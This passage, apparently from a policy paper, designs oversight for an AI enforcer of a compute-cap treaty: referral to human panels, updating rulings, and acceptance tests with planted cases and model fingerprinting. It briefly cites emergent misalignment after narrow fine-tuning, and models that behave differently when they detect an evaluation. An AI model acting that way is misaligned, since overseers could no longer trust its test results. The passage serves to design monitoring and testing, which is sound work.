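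Referral can also make parties willing to accept stronger penalties. If the prospect of a human hearing persuaded them to accept a penalty of 200 instead of 100, the expected penalty of 46.8 in the earlier example would double to 93.6, slightly more than under full automation. The body might be less willing to uphold the larger penalty, just as larger fines seem to have made EU ministers less willing to impose them. The effect would be limited, because the enforcer still punishes 40% of the breaches it detects without referring them. Even if the body never upheld a penalty, the expected penalty would be 72, though it would be zero for a party that could make every case doubtful.

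The other argument for a safety valve is that one wrongful penalty could end the treaty. Suppose an enforcer imposes ten penalties a year, each with a 1% chance of being plainly wrong. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 63%. If a third of such mistakes drove the accused state out of the treaty, the chance of losing at least one party that way would be about 28%.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how an automated system can repeat a mistake in interpreting the law. From 2015 the government estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income, and automatically demanded repayment where the average suggested an overpayment. The law did not permit this, but the government raised debts this way against more than 400,000 people before the scheme ended. It later settled a class action and repaid the money. A treaty enforcer would have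 far fewer cases, but a state can leave a treaty much more easily than a citizen can leave a welfare system.

Wrongful penalties weaken deterrence too, because a party that may be punished anyway has less reason to comply. If a compliant party faces a 10% chance of a penalty under full automation, the difference compliance makes falls from 90 to 80. Suppose referral cut that chance to 2% and the body upheld 60% of the penalties it reviewed in real breaches. The difference would then be 66.4, so accuracy alone would not justify referral in this example, and the stronger argument for it is that the parties would stay in the treaty.

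### Whose rulings people accept

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia gave about 6,000 Americans descriptions of legal cases decided by human or AI judges. Participants rated the process as fairer when the judge was human. The gap shrank when the AI process included a hearing and an understandable decision, and an AI judge that offered both could seem as fair as a human judge who did not. This suggests that the accused party should have a chance to answer even when an AI enforcer decides alone.

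Min Kyung Lee's *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions* (2018) found that people considered an algorithm about as fair as a manager at assigning work and setting schedules, but less fair at hiring and evaluating staff. By analogy, states might accept a machine's count of the operations in a computing run more readily than its judgment of the run's purpose.

The closest test of a machine with human review concerns forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), people chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. They chose the algorithm far more often if they could adjust its forecasts, and how much they could adjust them mattered little. If governments behaved the same way, a treaty could refer few cases to humans and still gain most of the acceptance that human review brings.

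Officials may be harder to persuade. *Algorithm Appreciation*, by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019), found that ordinary people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, but national security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary people did. All these experiments are several years old, and people now use AI far more. They measured opinions about cases that were hypothetical or had small personal stakes, whereas a government will first ask who built the enforcer and who can change it.

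### Designs that limit the loss

The Pact's ministers could spare a country without disputing the figures or the meaning of the rules. An AI treaty can deny the interpretive body that power by letting it decide only what the text means, as Section 2 proposed, while the enforcer applies the consequence. With 60% of breaches referred and a 55% chance of an adverse ruling, the expected penalty is 65.7. If the body could also waive penalties, and did so after half of its adverse rulings, the expected penalty would be 50.9, barely above the gain of 50.

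If members of the interpretive body cannot waive a penalty, they may instead find that no breach occurred. Leniency in the EU shifted similarly, from the ministers in 2003 to the Commission in 2016. Publishing the reasons for each ruling makes this harder, because a reading invented to spare one state will also bind the enforcer in cases involving that state's rivals. The parties should keep some way to stop a disastrous penalty, such as a waiver approved by nearly all the parties outside the dispute.

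Penalties that no institution can lift suit breaches that leave no room for interpretation, such as a training run at twice the compute cap or an undeclared data centre. The treaty has to remove the power to intervene, because a clear numerical limit does not guarantee enforcement. The EU's 3% deficit limit was clear, and finance ministers still spared France and Germany when they broke it.

Governments would respond by moving their breaches into the unclear area, but they would gain less there. Suppose State A can no longer risk doubling the cap and turns to a chain of smaller runs, worth 20 instead of 50. Even if the enforcer refers every such case, the body needs to uphold only 22% of the penalties to deter State A, down from 56%.

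Reverse voting greatly raises v. In the council of 15 from Section 7, it raised the chance that a measure stood from 26%, almost exactly the break-even point, to 92%. The expected penalty would rise from 50 to about 86. Under reverse voting, the result depends on whoever makes the proposal, as the 2016 case shows. An AI enforcer would not share the Commission's political worries, although whoever runs it might. The parties could split the decision as the EU does, with an ordinary vote on whether there was a breach and a reverse vote on whether to lift the penalty. Members would still have to find a breach before a lasting penalty applied.

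**A cap on referrals** looks like the simplest protection, and it would be more effective if it applied to each party separately. With a gain of 50, deterrence holds whatever the body does as long as the enforcer refers no more than 44% of breaches. A cap on the share of all events would not ensure this, because a party planning a breach could still make its own case one of the few referred. Professional tennis has used a version of the per-party cap, in which players could challenge line calls electronically but lost the right after a few failed challenges in a set.

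Limiting how often a party's questions can delay a penalty would work better than limiting the questions themselves. Once a party reached the limit, it could still ask, but the penalty would apply while it waited, and the organisation would refund it if the party won. A disputed training run would still need the temporary freeze and a quick ruling. A limit on failed questions alone would not work with a lenient body, since nearly every question would succeed. A limit on all questions would work, but a party with honest doubts could use up its allowance well before the year ended.

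## Turning rulings into enforcer behaviour and testing the arrangement

A limit on referrals is more workable if each question goes to the interpretive body only once. The enforcer then has to apply each ruling correctly to later cases, and how well it does this depends partly on how the treaty organisation puts the ruling into the system.

### A ruling and three later cases

Suppose the panel answers the two questions about State A from Section 2 as follows:

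> (a) Yes. When a party trains a model on the outputs of another model that it trained itself, the two efforts form one "training run", whenever and wherever each took place. (b) All the computation spent on the first model counts towards the cap. The treaty's words allow either reading, but the cap exists to limit how capable a model a party can build, and a party could defeat it by passing capability from one small run to the next. The text gives no basis for counting only a fraction of that computation. This ruling does not decide how to count a first model that another party trained, or a chain of more than two models.

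The enforcer applies these answers to the facts. If State A stopped its second run on day 10, as in the example in Section 7, it has used exactly 10^24 operations and has not violated the treaty, but it cannot continue the run.

State B trained a model with 0.8 × 10^24 operations a few months before the ruling. Soon after the ruling, in a different data centre, it starts training a second model on the first one's outputs and plans to use 0.4 × 10^24 operations. The ruling settles this case, and State B must stop the second training run halfway.

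State C plans to spend 0.7 × 10^24 operations on one model and 0.6 × 10^24 on a second. It trains the second mostly on ordinary text and uses the first only to score the second's answers. Scores are outputs, so the ruling's wording covers the case. The reasons behind the ruling fit less well, because a model probably gains less ability from another model's scores than from imitating its answers. The enforcer could find a breach only by extending the ruling.

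State D trains a model on the outputs of one that State E trained. The ruling leaves this question open.

A cautious enforcer would decide a case itself only if a ruling's wording and reasons both cover the case and none of the ruling's stated limits applies. It would decide State B's case and refer the other two.

### Three ways to update the enforcer

| Method | Speed | Side effects | What each party can check |
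|---|---|---|---|
| Add the ruling to a library that the AI consults | Hours | The AI may copy the outcome of a similar case although the reasons do not apply | Each party can read the entry and confirm that the enforcer uses the same library |
| Rewrite the rule | Days to draft, longer if the parties must agree | The new wording may change what the rule requires, or the AI may overlook the change | Each party can read the text but needs tests to see whether the AI follows it |
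| Retrain the model | Weeks, including new tests | Judgments on unrelated clauses may change | Each party can confirm that the new model is the approved one but cannot read what changed |

*Treaty-Following AI* mentions the first and third methods as ways to keep agents informed of later agreements between the parties, and treats a database as the more promising. That seems right for a single ruling, but an experiment with refund and claim requests revealed a weakness in using a library.

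In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave AI models a written policy, a borderline request and three past cases with recorded decisions. The past cases were copies of the request with a few details changed. Switching the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve", with everything else unchanged, raised the approval rate by about 30 to 55 percentage points in three models. In one example, a customer wanted a refund for a video game after an update removed a feature. A model approved the refund in none of six tries when the past cases were denials and in all six when they were approvals. When the past cases were instead modified copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect was only 9 points.

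State C's case is nearly identical to State A's but differs in one important way. An enforcer that sees "one run" recorded beside State A's facts may therefore reach the same result for State C without noticing that the reasons fit badly, and a narrow ruling can become a broad one. The comparison is limited because the models were told to decide by the written rules and were not bound by past cases. A treaty ruling does bind, so the parties want the enforcer to follow earlier rulings to some extent.

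The facts of past cases had the opposite effect. With the recorded decisions hidden, one model approved the borderline request 26 percentage points less often when shown cases that clearly deserved approval than when shown cases that deserved denial, perhaps because the request looked weaker beside the strong cases. The effect was about as large on requests that human reviewers thought deserved approval as on those they would have denied, so it did not simply correct mistakes. By analogy, an AI enforcer shown many flagrant treaty breaches could become more lenient toward a borderline one.

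The organisation can test for both effects by running the enforcer on State C's case with the recorded outcome hidden, then with the outcome reversed. If the enforcer's estimate changes a lot while the reasons and limits stay the same, the enforcer is copying outcomes.

Wrong entries are a separate danger. Yao and colleagues had a second model decide each past case afresh before the first model received it. This removed most of the shift caused by deliberately falsified records, but it fell short of the researchers' target, and the checking model added errors of its own. In a treaty, a model that replaced a recorded ruling with its own answer would be overruling the interpretive body, so the checking model should only flag suspect entries for the secretariat to compare with the signed rulings.

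### Rewriting the rule

He and colleagues developed a method for clarifying ambiguous rules. An AI model receives a rule and three conversations on which interpreters disagreed, then proposes ten new wordings. The single-model panel from Section 3 uses its 12 legal strategies to apply each wording to other disputed conversations. The method keeps the wording that produces the least disagreement and repeats the process for up to ten rounds, stopping earlier if the gains become negligible. A second version trains the proposing model, rewarding it for agreement among the interpreters and for staying close to the original text.

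He and colleagues tried this on the five rules the 12 interpreters disagreed on most, then tested the best new wordings on 5,000 fresh conversations. The average entropy of the verdicts fell from about 0.34 to 0.04 bits. For one rule, it fell from 0.41 to 0.03 bits when the wording changed from "minimize overall threats to humanity" to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity".

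Most of the seven people who compared the old and new wordings saw no substantial change in meaning in the versions the researchers selected. Yet one rule changed from requiring the AI to "discourage and oppose" torture to forbidding it to "promote or condone" torture. Staying silent satisfies the new rule but not the old one. Interpreters may agree more partly because the new rule requires less, which a treaty's lawyers would quickly notice. AI can help draft and test new wording, but the parties have to adopt it, because rewriting a treaty clause amends the treaty.

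A clearer text helps only if the enforcer follows it. *Jev-Guard* (2026) tested a model that checks whether AI agents' actions comply with a policy, and edited the policy without changing the model. The edits should have changed the verdict in 30 cases, and the model was right both before and after the edit in 21 of them. When the limit on keeping data fell from 90 days to 30, the model still found all six affected cases compliant. If the parties lowered the cap on training, an enforcer could make the same mistake.

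Long rulebooks add to the difficulty. In *SafePyramid* (2026), the average score of one compliance-checking model rose from 23.6% to 52.4% when it judged one rule at a time instead of a whole policy. The strongest general models gained less from this, but making the enforcer check each clause separately takes little effort. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a model that reads the relevant rules afresh for each decision handled new rules about as well as old ones after an update. This is somewhat reassuring, although the update included further training.

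### Retraining the model

Retraining puts the ruling into the model's parameters, where nobody can read it. It can also change behaviour on subjects outside the training. Betley and colleagues found that a model given a little further training on insecure code began to misbehave on unrelated topics. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a misbehaviour rate of 27.7% in one model after such narrow training, and a rate of zero when a particular pattern of internal activity was blocked during the training.

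Training on harmless material can have side effects too. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an experiment in which training a model on outdated bird names changed the identity it adopted, and *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites evidence that benign data can weaken a model's safety training.

None of this research trained models on legal rulings. Training on a few sound rulings is much milder than training on bad code, so the risk is probably small. But the benefit of retraining for one ruling is also small if a library entry takes effect within hours. The organisation should retrain the enforcer only when it replaces the model anyway, and fully test the new model before using it.

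### Contradictions and reversals

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) contrasts the common-law practice, in which a single precedent binds later courts, with a civil-law doctrine under which precedent gains force only after a long series of similar decisions. The civil-law doctrine protects against one bad ruling, but a treaty body that decides a few dozen cases a year could take a decade to build such a series. Each ruling by a full panel therefore needs to bind the enforcer at once.

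Two panels may then contradict each other. After each new entry, the enforcer should again answer every question that the interpretive body has already answered. If a new ruling changes one of the enforcer's answers, the two rulings may conflict, and the enforcer should send both to the full body. It should not choose between them or average them, because its answer could then depend on which ruling its search finds. Until the full body decides, the question counts as open and the pending rule applies.

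The parties also need a way to reverse a ruling. Section 6 suggested letting two-thirds of the parties outside the dispute replace it for future conduct. The secretariat would mark the entry as withdrawn, with the date, and look for other rulings and guidance that relied on it. Deleting the text may not fully undo its effect. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) found that removing a rule from coding agents' instructions lowered compliance by only about three-quarters as much as adding one raised it. Removing one copy of a duplicated rule changed little, presumably because the other copy remained.

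*Context Scaling* (2026) recommends that operators keep every version of an AI's stored records and of the model itself, and that auditors be able to check separately when either reverts to an earlier version. This matters for a treaty because undoing a library entry affects one ruling, while restoring an earlier model also undoes everything the model has learned since then.

### Asking the hard questions in advance

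Maas and Olasunkanmi call their idea of advance rulings on hypothetical cases "jurisprudential red teaming", after the red teams that attack a system to expose its weaknesses.

The method Zhang and colleagues used on AI companies' specifications could supply the cases. They drew 150,000 random pairs of values from a long list and, for each pair, had models write a request in which the two values conflicted. Then they produced two slanted versions of each request, one favouring each value. Filtering for disagreement and dropping near-duplicates cut more than 410,000 requests to about 44,000 that divided all 12 models. For a treaty, the pairs would be clauses, such as the cap on training and the protection of hospital services. The slanted versions would present the same facts, once as the accused might tell them and once as the accuser might.

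A human body could answer at most a few hundred of these. Three panels that each answered two questions a day would need about 34 working days to answer 200. Members should give reasons, as in a real case. The answers should be provisional because nobody has argued the other side with a government's full resources. The first party with a real case on a point should be able to reopen the answer.

### What happens to the referral rate

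Each ruling should prevent some future referrals. Suppose the enforcer at first refers 16 cases a year, spread evenly over 40 kinds of open question, and each ruling permanently settles one kind. Referrals would fall to about 11 a year after one year, 5 after three and 2 after five.

But new kinds of question will arise. If six appear each year, the referral rate is still about 9 a year after three years and levels off near 6. Under these assumptions, the long-run rate equals the number of new kinds of question per year, however many old ones the body has answered. If 20 appeared each year, the rate would rise toward 20.

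Ambiguous cases arise from new technology and from the parties. Once the panel has ruled on training with a model's outputs, a laboratory close to the cap has a reason to try a method the ruling does not mention, such as averaging the parameters of two separately trained models. The wording of a ruling can also be ambiguous, and State C's case depends on what the panel meant by "outputs".

A falling referral rate can therefore be a bad sign. The enforcer may have fewer open questions, or it may have started to treat open questions as settled because they resemble old cases. The random review of refusals from Section 2 can show which is happening. If the rate is falling and reviewers find more cases that the enforcer refused but should have referred, the enforcer is overgeneralising.

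### An acceptance test

A review team could run the five tests below before the treaty takes effect and again each year. Each rival would need a member on the team, or neither would trust the result.

| Test | What the reviewer does | Failure it reveals | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted cases | Mixes invented clear and unclear cases into ordinary monitoring data | The enforcer settles open questions itself, or refers settled ones | Add missing readings and reset the referral threshold |
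| Calibration | Compares stated probabilities with rulings the enforcer has not seen | The enforcer is too sure or not sure enough | Refit the step from panel vote to probability |
| Referral rates by party | Compares several years of referrals and reruns cases with the countries' names swapped | The enforcer doubts more, or less, when one country is involved | Replace the biased models or instructions and reopen affected cases |
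| Timed drills | Sends the interpretive body a mock case without warning | Members cannot meet or decide in time | Fill the rota, add a reserve panel or change an unworkable deadline |
| Running model | Compares the running system with the approved version | Someone has changed the model, its instructions or its library | Restore the approved version and recheck decisions since the last match |

The reviewer can define a planted case as clear if the members of the interpretive body, voting separately, all give the same answer, and as unclear if they split. If the enforcer refers all of 60 unclear cases, the reviewer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of similar cases. The clear cases need a pass mark too, because an enforcer that referred everything would pass the test on unclear cases. Some planted cases should be near-copies of settled ones with a decisive fact changed, like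 State C's. The reviewer keeps a sealed list of the planted cases and withdraws each one before it can lead to a penalty.

The enforcer should not be able to recognise the test. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that models sometimes change their behaviour when they detect an evaluation. The researcher Neel Guha listed five things to check in any test of legal AI (Lawfare, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, 2026): whether the cases resemble real ones, how subjective the right answers are, whether the test stays valid over time, whether its contents could leak into training data, and whether a developer could game it. Planting new cases each year would deal with leaks and make gaming harder.

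Leaks also threaten the calibration test, because an enforcer that finds the answer in its library will look perfectly calibrated. If the body has answered 200 hypothetical questions, the organisation could keep 60 of them out of the library for the test. Sixty questions would expose only large errors. If the enforcer gives 20 of them a 70% chance of a breach, the body could find a breach in 10 to 18 of those 20, and the result would still be consistent with the enforcer's estimate.

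Drills should test the fallback as well as the members. In one drill a year, the members could deliberately miss the deadline so that the reviewer can see whether the question goes to the standing panel. Another drill should run until the enforcer has applied the mock ruling to a mock case, since a ruling may arrive on time and still be too vague to use.

To check the running model, the reviewer needs a fingerprint of the whole system, a short code that a computer calculates from the files and that changes if anyone alters them. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes how this could work for an AI that helps score research grants. The AI runs in an isolated part of a processor, and the processor signs a report containing the fingerprint. An auditor checks that the signature comes from a genuine processor, that the fingerprint matches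 the approved version and that the report is not an old one sent again. Each decision also carries a signed record that ties it to its input. For a treaty, the fingerprint should cover the library and the instructions as well as the model. Bicakci stresses that a match does not show that the decision was good, so the other four tests are still necessary.

*Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google and Amazon already sell the hardware, although their main services for running AI models do not yet offer such a check. It estimates that providers could comply with a requirement in two to three years. A harder problem is that a government may distrust processors from its rival's companies. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to gather raw evidence of what a computing cluster does without relying on those processors.

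The two rivals could also each run a copy of the enforcer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol in which two competing servers perform the same computation and a referee can identify the correct output in relatively few steps. Full cryptographic proofs can take hundreds of seconds per question for large models. The paper also describes a less demanding alternative, in which the operator commits to a record of the computation and reveals a few randomly chosen parts of it. A treaty enforcer handles few enough doubtful cases that even the slow proofs might be practical for those.

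### State A's case from detection to updated rule

The dates below are invented. They assume the freeze and the on-call members from Section 7, and a panel that rules within 10 days of the freeze.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2031 | State A starts its second run. The enforcer detects that the training data come from State A's first model. Its panel of models votes 14 to 6 for a breach, which calibration turns into a 55% chance. It refers both questions to the interpretive body. |
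| 2 March | The members on call find the question genuine and order State A to stop when the combined total reaches the cap. |
| 6 March | State A and its rival send in their arguments. |
| 10 March | The total reaches 10^24 operations. State A stops, and inspectors confirm it. |
| 20 March | The full panel rules that the two efforts are one run and publishes its reasons. The enforcer finds no breach and bars State A from continuing. |
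| 21 March | The secretariat adds the ruling to the library. The enforcer answers all its earlier questions again, and none of the answers changes. |
| 23 March | Each party confirms the fingerprint of the new library. Reviewers test near-copies of the case with the outcome hidden and reversed. |
| 14 April | The enforcer applies the ruling to State B without a referral. |
| 12 May | The enforcer refers State C's case, because the words of the ruling cover it but the reasons may not. |
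| 26 May | The panel rules that using a model only to score answers does not link two runs. |
| 10 June | The secretariat tests ten AI-drafted wordings of the definition on the panel of models, and the interpretive body chooses one. |
| 30 June | The parties adopt it: "A party shall add to a training run the computation it spent on any model whose outputs the new model learns to imitate." |
| 1 July | The enforcer starts using the new definition after passing a fresh set of planted cases. The definition counts only one model back, so the enforcer will refer the first chain of three. |
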